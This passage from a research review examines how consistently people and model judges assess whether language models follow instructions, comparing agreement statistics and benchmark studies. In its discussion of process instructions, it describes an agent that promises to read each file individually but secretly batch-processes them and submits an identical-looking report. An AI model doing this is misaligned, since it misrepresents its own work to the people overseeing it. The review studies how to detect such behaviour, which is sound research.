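# How well people judge whether a language model followed its instructions

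## What it means to follow an instruction, and how judgments of it are scored

Instruction following is the ability of a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text, to do what a person asks in ordinary language. An output complies if it does what the person asked. Many models now also work as agents that open files, run commands and send messages for a user, so their actions must comply as well as their text. To find out how often models comply, researchers commonly show people an instruction and an output and ask them to judge whether the output complies. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, object that this is slow and expensive, and that a second group of people may not reproduce the first group's judgments. Yet researchers usually test the cheaper alternatives against human judgments, so any unreliability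 in those judgments also affects the tests.

Suppose an office manager gives an agent a folder of forty customer complaints and asks it to open and read each one individually, then write a summary for the board of no more than 200 words in a calm and constructive tone. She also expects, but does not write down, that the summary will not name any customers. A word counter can check the length. Someone has to read the summary to judge its tone, and two readers may disagree. The log of the agent's actions shows whether it opened the complaints one at a time or ran a script over the whole folder. The expectation about names is the hardest to judge because the request does not mention it. A judge has to find out what the manager wanted, either by asking her or by watching whether she sends the summary on or corrects it first.

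### Kinds of instruction

A constraint is one separately checkable requirement within an instruction. The manager wrote three of them, on length, tone and method of reading. Researchers split instructions into constraints because an output can meet one and miss another. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *MCJudgeBench*, a test set for model judges (language models prompted to decide whether an output complied). The instruction requires two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response is two grammatical sentences about a pond and a fox, but it includes the words "near", "lone" and "tree". It meets the constraints on sentence count and grammar but breaks the one on the letter.

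Annotators are the people who label outputs for a study, whether they are experts, crowd workers or users. The reference label is the verdict that a study treats as correct. Annotators supplied it in the "e" example, but in other studies it comes from a program, an error that the researchers planted, a log, or adjudication between annotators who disagreed. Studies also differ in how they score half-met constraints, so the same outputs can get rather different compliance rates. Lee and colleagues keep "partial" as a separate label from "yes" and "no". Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, score each constraint on a scale, convert the score to a fraction and count 0.5 or more as compliance.

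In *The Stability Trap*, a study of automated auditing for human-resources software, Shergadwala (2026) calls an instruction objective if a true-or-false answer exists and subjective if the answer depends on how a reader interprets the tone or style. An objective instruction can still be hard for a program to check. "No more than 200 words" and "mention only complaints that are in the folder" are both objective, but a line of code can check the first, while the second takes a careful reader.

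How strict a judge should be also depends on the kind of constraint. Basta and Kaafar (2026), in *DIALEVAL*, sort requirements into content, format, style, logic and number, and hold that people accept a paraphrase of required content but want numbers to be exact. In their example, an instruction says to include the value 42 and the response says "approximately 42", which passes if the requirement is treated as content but fails if it is treated as a number. Two equally careful annotators can therefore disagree because they classify the requirement differently.

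A judge who sees only the summary may be unable to tell whether the model followed a conditional instruction. If the manager had added "flag any complaint that mentions an injury", a summary with no flags could be correct, because no complaint mentioned one, or it could be a failure. Shergadwala calls this problem "counterfactual blindness" and excludes conditional instructions from the study. A judge who also has the forty complaints can resolve it, though, by checking them for injuries.

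The manager's wish that the agent read each complaint individually is a process instruction, meaning that it concerns how to do the work rather than what the work should produce. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, makes the same distinction and builds a benchmark on a similar instruction, to open each file individually with a reading tool and without scripts. A model can promise to do this, then process all the files in one batch and hand in a report that looks the same. Shin argues from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, that no human or machine judge who sees only the text can recover conduct that the text does not reflect. The argument is sound, but its scope is limited because a text often reflects some of the conduct. If complaint thirty-one contains a planted oddity and the summary mentions it, the agent must have processed that complaint, but a judge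 would need the log to know whether it used a script.

### The wording and the purpose

Literal compliance means doing what the words ask and no more. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), a study of agents that work for a project's owner, includes a prompt labeled "Literal" that sets out this standard. Under this prompt, the agent treats the owner's explicit requests as "the complete specification". It does not consult the project's documentation to infer further requirements, and it leaves unrelated defects alone even where fixing them would improve the project. By this standard, a summary full of customers' names fully complies with the manager's request.

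The title of that work expresses the rival view, that an instruction is a clue to what its writer wants. Few people would go so far as to let an agent do whatever it thinks the writer would welcome. *SpecEval* (2025), which concerns the behaviour specifications that models are supposed to obey, reproduces a rule that takes a middle position. Under this rule, the assistant should consider the underlying intent and the context as well as the literal wording, but never pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor imply. The assistant could probably leave out the customers' names under such a rule, but it could not rewrite the company's complaints procedure, however useful that might be. Many cases between these two are open to argument.

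Two annotators can both understand the instruction correctly and still disagree about the summary with the names in it, because it follows the instruction's wording but not its purpose. A study has to tell its annotators which standard to use, or it cannot distinguish confusion about the task from real disagreement about the output. The literal standard should be easier to apply consistently. The purpose standard is closer to what the manager cares about, but annotators who have never met her have to guess what she wanted.

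Compliance is also separate from getting the task right. Purpura and colleagues point out that a model can do either without the other. For example, a calm, 180-word summary may follow the instructions on tone and length but misreport the complaints, while an accurate summary may run to 400 words and break the length limit.

### Three questions about a verdict

Studies of these judgments measure whether judges agree with each other, whether they are right, or whether the result served the person who gave the instruction.

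In annotation studies, several annotators, or annotators and a model judge, label the same outputs, and researchers measure agreement by counting how often the labels match. Testing whether judges are right requires a reference label that does not depend on their opinion, so experimenters plant errors or keep logs and then check which judges notice the errors. Transcript audits similarly compare records of what an agent wrote and did with a company policy or a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model).

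To learn whether the result served its user, researchers compute an outcome-based metric, a score based on the decisions that followed or the final state of the work rather than on opinions of the text. In choice experiments, they calculate a match rate by comparing an agent's choices with those its user made independently. In other experiments, they deliberately leave a requirement out of the request and check whether the finished work meets it anyway. Ablation experiments remove or replace part of an instruction to test whether that part caused the output to comply, which judging a single output cannot show. For example, if a summary is calm and constructive with or without the sentence requesting that tone, the sentence did not cause the summary to comply.

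Agreement among annotators, the accuracy of their judgments, and the user's satisfaction are separate measures, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another. Suppose a manager asks an agent to read each complaint individually and write a summary. Ten annotators who see only the summary may all accept that the agent read each complaint individually, and all be wrong. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) makes the same point about choosing a model judge, noting that agreement statistics measure consistency with another source of labels, while the aim is accuracy against the truth. The manager may also be unhappy with a summary that every annotator correctly passed.

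### Agreement, kappa and AC1

Agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It is simple and it can flatter. Take two annotators who label 100 outputs. Each calls 90 of them compliant, and they give the same verdict on 84. Those figures fix every cell of the table:

| | B: compliant | B: not compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: compliant** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **A: not compliant** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
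| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Now suppose that the annotators had ignored the outputs and handed out their verdicts at random, each still saying "compliant" nine times in ten. Both would say "compliant" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the outputs and "not compliant" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they would agree on 0.82 of them by luck. Cohen's kappa expresses how far the real agreement exceeds this, as a share of the most by which it could:

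kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

With observed agreement of 0.84 and expected agreement of 0.82, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If each annotator had instead called 50 of the 100 outputs compliant, the expected agreement would be 0.5, and the same 84% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

The low kappa in the table above reflects real disagreement about which outputs failed. Of the 18 outputs that at least one annotator rejected, both rejected only two. Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a "kappa paradox", and many regard it as a defect, but the low value is appropriate here if the purpose is to find the failures.

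Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa for cases where most items get the same label. It uses the same formula but sets the expected agreement to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the two judges call compliant. This assumes that judges agree by chance only on items where a judge is unsure. For the table, the expected agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is about 0.80. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern at a clinic in Thailand, where pairs of raters interviewed 67 patients for personality disorders. One pair agreed on 17 of 19 patients for antisocial personality disorder, which gave a kappa of 0.44 and an AC1 of 0.87. The team, which included AC1's inventor, Kilem Gwet, recommends AC1 as the more stable measure.

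AC1 is steadier than kappa, but it is also generous. The two annotators who give verdicts at random, nine in ten of them "compliant", would have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.78, only slightly below the 0.80 of the pair in the table. Shergadwala's preference for AC1 is defensible, because he runs the same model judge many times and expects almost identical verdicts, which can make kappa unstable or undefined. But he then interprets the AC1 values on a verbal scale that Landis and Koch made for kappa, and on that scale the random annotators would be in "substantial" agreement. If a study prints the full table of counts, readers can calculate either figure themselves.

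Studies still commonly report raw agreement alone, though it can be much higher than kappa, which corrects for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) scored 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51. Lopsided labels are the likelier cause of the gap, because they raise the agreement expected by chance. The paper instead attributes it to evenly balanced labels, but two equally common labels produce an expected agreement of only 0.5, and Gemini's figures imply about 0.69. For the same reason, the agreement of 0.94 that Purpura and colleagues report between two experts is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the outputs the experts passed.

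### False passes and false fails

Measured against a reference label, a judge can err by accepting an output that does not comply (a false pass) or rejecting one that does (a false fail). Suppose that annotator B's labels in the table are the reference and A is the judge under test. A is right 84% of the time, but it accepts eight of the ten outputs that do not comply, a false-pass rate of 80%. It also rejects eight of the 90 compliant outputs, a false-fail rate of about 9%. The overall accuracy does not show that A misses most of the outputs a reviewer would want to catch.

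Compliance data are often this lopsided. In Lee and colleagues' test set, 555 of the 653 reference labels are "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right on 85% of the constraints. Besides accuracy, they report a score that gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. *Balanced Accuracy* recommends the measure in its title for the same purpose. This measure is the average of the share of compliant outputs that a judge accepts and the share of non-compliant outputs that it rejects. Annotator A scores about 0.56 on it, while a judge that accepts everything scores 0.5.

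Which error is worse depends on the task. A false fail on the manager's summary wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while a false pass on the customers' names means the board sees those names.

### Checking by program

One way to avoid unreliable judges is to ask only for things that a program can check. IFEval, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues published in November 2023, made this approach standard. It uses 25 types of what they call "verifiable instructions", such as writing more than 400 words, avoiding commas, answering in JSON (a structured data format) or mentioning a keyword at least three times. To build the 541 prompts, they attached one to three of these instructions to a basic request and discarded illogical combinations. They then had a model rephrase the rest for variety and edited each prompt by hand. A short program checks whether each response complied.

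In their tests, GPT-4 met 84% of the individual constraints but met every constraint in only 77% of the prompts. For the small version of Google's PaLM 2, the figures were 56% and 43%. Both models are old, and the results are now useful mainly for showing that a score per constraint is higher than a score per request.

Even here, verdicts can be wrong. One instruction asks the model to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that line in bold, the formatting marks prevent a plain text match and the program records a false fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which also passes a response if it complies after the program strips the bold marks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The loose score corrects this false fail but can cause false passes, because a response that runs over its word limit may fit once the first line is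 gone. GPT-4's score per constraint rose by about two points under the loose rule, but the scores alone don't show how much of that rise came from corrected false fails and how much from new false passes.

Zhou and colleagues exclude instructions such as "write with a funny tone" from IFEval because the standard for meeting them is unclear. Its programs check only the response, so they can't check whether the model followed instructions about its process or met wishes the user left unstated. They also don't check whether the answer is true. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words, and the program would pass a made-up name within that limit. Purpura and colleagues object that some of the constraints, such as a quota of words in capitals, have little to do with real use. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, which introduces a successor called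 IFBench, reports that most models overfit to the small set of constraints in existing tests and do much worse on unfamiliar ones.

To estimate how many real instructions a program could check, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined the context files in which software developers leave standing instructions for coding agents. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of these files and judged that 44% passed three tests: the instruction is explicit, it names a concrete action, and compliance can be verified from the files the agent changed. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 28% passed. The model's figure was higher mostly because it had been too ready to call instructions verifiable. The team then tried to generate a checking script for each instruction the model had passed, and got an acceptable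 one for 63%.

The scripts tended to check for violations and report compliance if they found none, so a script about naming in Python code would pass a change that contained no Python. Voria and colleagues therefore ran each script only on changes that touched the relevant kind of file. That fix doesn't help with an instruction like "run the linter" (a tool that scans code for mistakes), which is clear but leaves nothing in the finished files to show whether the agent did it. Instructions about building and running the software made up 9% of the explicit, concrete instructions, but only 3% of those that the model also judged verifiable from the files.

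## Annotation studies: how far people agree with each other and with model judges

In some studies, two annotators almost never disagree about whether a model followed its instructions, while in others they agree only moderately more often than they would by chance. The causes of this variation matter because researchers also use annotators' labels to decide whether a model judge can replace the annotators.

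### Where annotators mostly agree

The highest agreement figure comes from *COMPORCA* (Glass and Miron, 2026), which examined how many of the 4.2 million examples in OpenOrca, a public training dataset of requests and model-written answers, fail to do what the request asks, and which ones. A model judge labelled the whole dataset. To check its labels, Glass labelled 450 examples by hand, and a volunteer from outside the project, given a written codebook and 15 minutes of coaching, independently labelled 150 of them. The two people agreed on 96.7% of the shared examples, for a kappa of 0.93. About half of these examples were non-compliant, so label imbalance explains little of the raw agreement.

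The annotators judged only whether a response tried to deliver the requested content, so a wrong or poor answer could still count as compliant. The codebook also included a rule for a common hard case, where the request asks a question about a passage that does not contain the answer. A response that points this out is compliant if the request lists "not enough information" among the possible answers, and non-compliant otherwise. Someone without the codebook could reasonably have decided differently. Because Glass wrote both the codebook and the judge's prompt, the paper claims only that the two annotators applied the definition consistently.

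Purpura and colleagues had two experts judge 250 responses, deciding whether each met a single constraint, such as keeping to a given tone or supporting every claim. The experts' agreement was 0.94. Other figures in the paper give a rough idea of how many responses they passed. The model judge, GPT-4o-mini, passed about 94% of outputs on constraints of this kind but matched each expert on only 82% or 83%. If the sample resembled the rest of the data, the experts must have passed between 76% and 89% of the responses. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be between about 0.7 and 0.84, which is good but less impressive than 0.94 sounds.

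Annotators can agree closely even when they choose among three labels instead of two. For their benchmark of single constraints, Lee and colleagues had three annotators choose between "yes", "partial" and "no". Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two raters, was 0.88, and pairs of annotators ranged from 0.81 to 0.93. But the sample they all labelled was small. It covered a tenth of the 141 instructions, or perhaps 65 constraints, and if "yes" was as common there as in the full set, only about ten of those constraints had a different label. A few different verdicts would have changed kappa noticeably.

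### Where they agree less

In *FollowBench* (2023), an early benchmark that adds up to five constraints to a request one at a time, three experts gave a single verdict on whether each of 100 responses met all of its constraints. They agreed on 85%, but it is unclear whether this is an average over pairs of experts or the share of responses on which all three agreed. The models tested, all from 2023, met every constraint between 39% and 73% of the time. At those pass rates, 85% agreement between two people corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6 to 0.7.

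Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had 22 college students, who had all passed a qualifying test, judge whether responses in *IF-RewardBench* met individual constraints. Two students judged each response independently, with a kappa of 0.67. An inspector then made spot checks, relabelled items where the verdicts differed and discussed them with the students until they reached a consensus. A later round of cross-checking gave a kappa of 0.87. The first kappa better reflects how far two trained people agree when they work alone, because the cross-checking came after the corrections.

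Crowd workers agreed less in *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), which tested voice agents that must resume a fixed procedure, such as booking a home inspection, after the caller interrupts. In one experiment, workers answered yes-or-no questions about whether a single reply met criteria written for that interruption. After a caller's "mm-hm", for instance, the agent should continue from where it stopped without repeating itself. In another experiment, different workers chose which of two replies better met a stated criterion. Pairs of workers gave the same answer 73% of the time in the yes-or-no experiment and 72% in the other, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.43.

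In *HREF* (2024), Lyu, Wang and colleagues gave crowd workers a looser task, which was to pick the better of two responses to an instruction or declare a tie. The team hired 16 of the 50 people who took a qualifying test. Four people judged each of 1,752 pairs, and on average one person's choice matched the most common choice of the other three 67% of the time. Choosing at random would have matched 48% of the time. Applying the formula for kappa to those two numbers gives about 0.36.

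In *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following* (2023), Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues had at least three people read each of 900 short answers to requests about a document, such as an email or a news story. Each person said whether the answer followed the instruction, then rated how well it did so from 1 to 5. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters and can count near misses on a scale as partial agreement. Alpha was 0.54 for the yes-or-no question and 0.11 for the rating.

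In the table below, "est." marks a value worked out from other numbers in the same source.

| Study | Annotators | What they judged | Labels | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass and Miron | a researcher and a coached volunteer | whole response, one narrow question | compliant or not | 96.7% | 0.93 |
| Lee and colleagues | three annotators | one constraint | yes, partial, no | not given | 0.88 |
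| Purpura and colleagues | two experts | one constraint | yes or no | 94% | 0.7–0.84 (est.) |
| Wen and colleagues | trained students | one constraint | yes or no | not given | 0.67 before discussion |
| *FollowBench* | three experts | whole response, all constraints | yes or no | 85% | 0.6–0.7 (est.) |
| Skopek and colleagues | three or more raters | whole response | yes or no | not given | 0.54 |
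| Tang and colleagues | crowd workers | two replies, one criterion | a choice | 72% | 0.43 |
| Tang and colleagues | crowd workers | one reply, listed criteria | yes or no | 73% | 0.40 |
| Lyu and colleagues | screened crowd workers | two responses, overall | a choice or a tie | 67% | 0.36 (est.) |
| Skopek and colleagues | three or more raters | whole response | 1 to 5 | not given | 0.11 |

### What could explain the spread

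The studies at the top of the table differ from those at the bottom in several ways. Glass and the volunteer answered one narrow question using a codebook, while Lyu and colleagues' crowd workers compared two responses as a whole. No single study varies all four of the unit of judgment, the kind of label, the annotators' expertise and their guidance, so nobody yet knows how much each affects agreement. A few studies change one of these and hold the others more or less fixed.

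Two people should agree less often about a whole response than about a single constraint, because a whole response gives them more chances to disagree. If two experts agree on any single constraint 94% of the time, and their disagreements on different constraints are independent, they will agree on all three of three constraints 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 83% of the time. Their overall verdicts will match slightly more often, because two people can reject the same response for different reasons. The instructions in *FollowBench* have three constraints on average, and its experts' 85% agreement is close to this prediction, so they may have been about as reliable on each constraint as the experts in Purpura and colleagues' study.

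However, splitting an instruction into parts does not guarantee agreement. The crowd workers who judged interrupted phone calls had a short list of written criteria and still reached a kappa of only 0.40, while Glass and the volunteer judged whole responses and rarely disagreed. Agreement seems to depend more on how much people have to weigh to answer the question than on how much text they have to read.

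*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compares a model judge with human reviewers on 30 pairs of creative texts. One reviewer read each pair and said which text followed the constraints better and, separately, which was better written. The model judge answered the same questions. Agreement between the judge and the reviewers, measured by weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses), was 0.54 on constraints and 0.08 on writing quality. The reviewers, texts and answer format were the same for both questions, so the gap probably comes from the questions themselves, though 30 pairs can give only rough figures. When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, the judge kept its preference on quality in 83% of pairs and on constraints in 77%, so its lower agreement with reviewers on quality does not appear to come from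 being less consistent.

The label scale also has a large effect. In Skopek and colleagues' study, the same raters judged the same outputs for both questions, but agreement fell from 0.54 on the yes-or-no question to 0.11 on the five-point scale. People apparently shared an idea of what counts as following an instruction, but not of what separates a 3 from a 4. The office manager from the earlier example would probably get more consistent answers by asking her colleagues whether the summary is calm than by asking how calm it is.

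In that study, the yes-or-no question always came first. In *InFoBench* (2024), three experts worked in the opposite order, scoring each response from 1 to 5 before checking it requirement by requirement, so that the detailed check could not influence the overall score. Whichever method comes second benefits from a second look at the response. The five-point scale still did worse in Skopek and colleagues' data despite coming second, which makes the comparison more convincing, but a study that randomised the order would be cleaner.

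Whether people judge one response or choose between two seems to matter less. Tang and colleagues got nearly the same kappa both ways, although with different workers and criteria. The low agreement among Lyu and colleagues' annotators therefore probably comes from what they had to compare rather than from having to choose. They agreed about 74% of the time on tasks that involved reasoning over numbers or extracting facts from a text, but only about 63% on brainstorming and summarising. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people weigh content, detail and tone differently when a task is open-ended.

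Experts appear to agree more than crowd workers do, but none of these studies gave the same items to both groups. The volunteer who labelled OpenOrca had no previous contact with the project and still matched Glass almost perfectly. Tang and colleagues' workers each judged about 20 items, which left little time to get used to the task, and they saw a model-written summary of the call instead of the full conversation. Lack of practice and context may explain their disagreements just as well as lack of expertise does.

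The evidence that codebooks and training improve agreement is indirect. In Wen and colleagues' project, agreement rose from 0.67 to 0.87 after inspectors discussed the disputed labels with the students, but the labels had also changed in the meantime. A written rule should help with a case like the unanswerable question, where both verdicts are defensible and people only need to pick the same one. For the same reason, a codebook can produce very high agreement on a definition that the person who gave the instruction would reject.

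### Testing model judges against people

A model judge costs far less than a human annotator, so researchers want to know when it can replace one. They run the judge on outputs that people have already labelled and compare its labels with theirs. Some report how often the judge matches individual annotators. Others first combine the annotators' labels into a reference label, by majority vote or discussion, and compare the judge's label with that.

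Wen and colleagues used the second method with 6,011 responses to 842 instructions, and had a new group of people do the same task for comparison. They report F1 scores, which for violations combine the share of real violations that a judge finds with the share of the violations it reports that are real. F1 is high only if both shares are high. They also used each judge's verdicts to rank several responses to the same instruction, and compared these rankings with the reference ranking using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

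| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints violated | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The best judges recognise compliance about as well as people do but are worse at spotting violations, which is usually the reason for having a judge. The labels in the human row came from two annotators and an inspector, so one person working alone would probably score closer to Gemini 3 Pro. The judges did best on constraints about numbers and format. They did worst, and trailed people by the most, on style and on what Wen and colleagues call situation, where a constraint depends on the setting or role that the instruction describes. Responses from stronger models were also harder for the judges to assess, so a judge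 that passed its test on last year's outputs may need to be tested again on newer ones.

A model judge's performance also depends on how researchers pose the question. In Wen and colleagues' tests, general-purpose models ranked responses better when they checked one constraint at a time than when they compared two responses overall. The correlation for GLM-4.6, an open-weight Chinese model, was 0.42 with the checklist and 0.27 without it. *FollowBench* reported a similar effect earlier for GPT-4, which matched the experts' majority verdict on 88% of responses when its prompt showed how each constraint had been added to the instruction, and on 79% without that history. The match fell to 67% when GPT-4 instead scored each response out of ten and the researchers counted scores above five as compliant. Like the people in Skopek and colleagues' study, GPT-4 did better with a yes-or-no question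 than with a scale, although the scoring prompt also asked about general quality.

Lee and colleagues tested somewhat newer judges. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 86% of their constraints, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83% and GPT-5.2 on 81%. Always answering "yes" would score 85%, more than two of the three models. The models did clearly better than a constant "yes" on the F1 score averaged across the three labels, scoring between 0.60 and 0.64 against about 0.31. "Partial" was the hardest label, and the judges often answered "yes" instead.

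Model judges can also label the same item differently from one run to the next. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same items with random sampling. GPT-5.2 changed its label at least once on 15% of the constraints, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5%. An agreement figure based on a single run therefore depends partly on chance. Reasoning raised the average F1 of every model that the team tested with and without it, but it made GPT-5.2's labels less stable across runs.

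A broader comparison suggests that compliance with instructions is one of the easier things for a model to judge. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges*, tested 11 models on 20 sets of human labels, on subjects ranging from grammar to medical safety. GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels was 0.84 on ordinary instruction-following items, compared with an average of 0.28 over all the sets with categorical labels. Its kappa was 0.58 on adversarial items, where an attractive style can lead a judge to prefer the response that follows the instruction less well. Kappa fell further for weaker models, from 0.72 to 0.20 for Mixtral 8x22B. Newer models may do better on adversarial items, but the drop shows that a judge can do well on an ordinary sample partly because the response with the more attractive style usually also follows the instruction better.

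The mix of compliant and non-compliant outputs in a sample also affects measured agreement. Glass and Miron ran their judge, LongCat-2.0, five times on every example and kept a label only if all five runs agreed. On the hand-labelled sample, which deliberately included many non-compliant examples, these labels matched the human ones 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84. Reweighting the same labels to reflect the whole collection, which is overwhelmingly compliant, raised raw agreement to 97% but lowered kappa to 0.44.

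When failures are rare, it is also hard to count how many a judge misses. People checked 150 sampled examples that the judge had passed in every run and found four non-compliant responses. The judge passed about four million examples this way, so the same rate would mean some 107,000 missed failures, about twice the 54,000 it flagged. Glass and Miron warn that four cases are too few to support an estimate, and they say their non-compliance label covers only part of the failures in the collection.

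### When people and a judge read the instruction differently

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, 2026) studied ways of steering what a model writes about and used another model, OLMo2-32B, to score the results. To check the judge, the researchers scored 1,200 short texts themselves as 0, 1 or 2, using the same scoring instructions. Agreement between the researchers and the judge, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.78 on whether the text contained the intended topic and 0.62 on fluency, but only 0.46 on whether it followed the instruction.

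In almost half of the disagreements about instruction following (176 cases), the researchers gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Most of these resembled a response to the prompt "Explain a belief", in which the model wrote that a belief is a deep personal conviction that someone holds about a subject. The judge accepted this as an explanation, but the researchers marked it down, presumably because they expected the model to choose a particular belief and explain it. When they set this pattern aside, Macocco and colleagues found that agreement on instruction following was close to agreement on the other two measures.

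Both readings fit the words, though most people who typed that prompt would probably want what the researchers wanted. More annotators from the same team might not have revealed the problem, because the researchers seem to have shared a reading. Their average kappa across the measures was 0.82 on 30 texts that they all scored. They found the cause by checking which cells in the table of counts held the disagreements and then reading the texts. A single agreement figure would have made the judge look unreliable in general, when it mostly disagreed with the researchers on one recurring kind of prompt.

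Glass and Miron found a more extreme case. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same prompt as their main judge, and it matched the human labels on only 51% of the 450 examples, against 83% for a single run of LongCat-2.0. It identified fewer than one in ten of the non-compliant responses. DeepSeek's model usually accepted a response saying that the passage did not contain the answer, which the codebook normally counts as a failure. The model's interpretation is a plausible description of what a helpful assistant should do. Choosing a model judge for compliance also means choosing an interpretation of the instruction, and the written prompt may not determine which interpretation the judge applies.

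### Why a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

In several studies a model judge matches people slightly more often than people match each other. This sounds like a paradox, but simple arithmetic can produce it. Imagine yes-or-no items on which each person is right 85% of the time, and suppose that one person's mistakes are independent of another's. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

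0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745

Suppose two people each give the correct one of two possible labels on 85% of the items, and their mistakes are independent. They agree with each other on 74.5% of the items, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 85%. A judge that is right on a share *a* of the items, with mistakes independent of theirs, agrees with each person on 0.85*a* + 0.15(1 − *a*) of them, which is more than 74.5% whenever *a* is above 0.85. Under these assumptions, a judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other must be more accurate than the average person.

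Tang and colleagues' data only just fit this pattern. In the experiment where workers chose between two replies, their main judge, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with people 75% of the time, while people agreed with each other 72% of the time. In the yes-or-no experiment, the judge's kappa was slightly higher than the workers' own (0.41 against 0.40), but its raw agreement was lower (71% against 73%). Tang and colleagues explain that the judge applies one standard throughout, while the standards of the 30 or so workers in each experiment differed slightly, so a comparison between two workers includes the quirks of both. They conclude that the judge is statistically indistinguishable from one more annotator, which is fair given how small the differences are.

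By the same arithmetic, GPT-4 may be slightly less accurate than a single expert, although *FollowBench* presents GPT-4's 88% agreement with the experts as better than the experts' own 85%. The 88% measures agreement with the majority of three experts, and a majority is more accurate than one person. If two experts agree on 85% of responses and their mistakes are independent, each expert is right about 92% of the time and the majority about 98%. A judge that matches this majority on 88% of responses is right just under 90% of the time.

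Individual disagreements can also matter less than they seem when the purpose is to compare models. Tang and colleagues had people and the judge rank five voice models. The two rankings were the same for the yes-or-no questions and differed only in the order of two neighbouring models for the choices between replies. Mistakes on single replies had largely averaged out. Averaging doesn't help someone who has to judge a single reply, such as an office manager deciding whether to send one summary to the board.

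### Errors that judges and people share

All of these calculations assume that mistakes are independent, but people and judges may instead agree because the same things mislead them. Bavaresco and colleagues raise this possibility about their own study and advise also checking the reliability of the human annotators where the task calls for it.

Suppose we change the example so that on one item in ten, a fluent but non-compliant response fools every person. On the other nine, each person is independently right about 94% of the time, so each person's overall accuracy is still 85%. Two people now agree on about 91% of the items. A judge that makes the shared mistake and no others agrees with each person on 95%, while a perfect judge agrees with each person on only 85%. A researcher who chose the judge that agreed more with people would therefore pick the biased one.

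There are signs that annotators share tendencies of this kind. Lyu and colleagues included among their automatic judges a crude rule that always chose the shorter response, regardless of the instruction. On open questions such as whether tomatoes contain MSG, this rule matched the annotators' majority 62% of the time, while an additional annotator matched it 60% of the time. Shorter answers to factual questions may have been better, since a long answer has more room for mistakes, or the annotators may simply have liked them. The agreement figures would be the same either way.

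Bavaresco and colleagues found that on graded scales, every model they tested tracked non-experts' ratings more closely than experts' ratings. They suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which the models pick up best, but they call this speculative. The expert and non-expert ratings came from different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain the gap.

Model judges seem to share mistakes. Tang and colleagues' second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, came from a different company than the first, yet the two gave the same verdict on 87% of the choices between replies and 86% of the yes-or-no questions. If the workers and both judges made mistakes independently, the judges' rates of agreement with the workers would imply that they match each other only about 76% and 72% of the time. The comparison is rough because the judges' figures cover more models and combine three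 runs each, but a gap of more than ten points is hard to reconcile with independent mistakes. Agreement between the two judges is therefore weaker evidence that a verdict is right than agreement between two independent judges would be.

Telling accuracy apart from shared error requires a test with a known right answer. Adding more annotators of the same kind would not be enough, because a majority vote removes the mistakes individual annotators make but not the ones most of them share.

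## Experiments with a known right answer: how often people are correct

When researchers plant a defect in the work, or log an agent's actions and show people only its text, they know the right answer before they ask anyone. They can then identify a mistake even if every judge makes it, instead of counting it as agreement.

Such tests can also separate false passes from false fails, as long as the sample includes both flawed and sound work. However, the results depend on which defects the researcher chose. Nearly every reader would catch a customer's name planted in the first line of the office manager's summary, but far fewer would notice a wrong date for one complaint. A detection rate from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to another task, and comparisons within an experiment are more informative.

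### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Each task had a written brief that listed the requirements for one function, such as adding up each member's charges. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and ask the agent about it. The code had to pass an automatic check before they could submit it, and they were warned in the instructions that this check covered only basic functionality.

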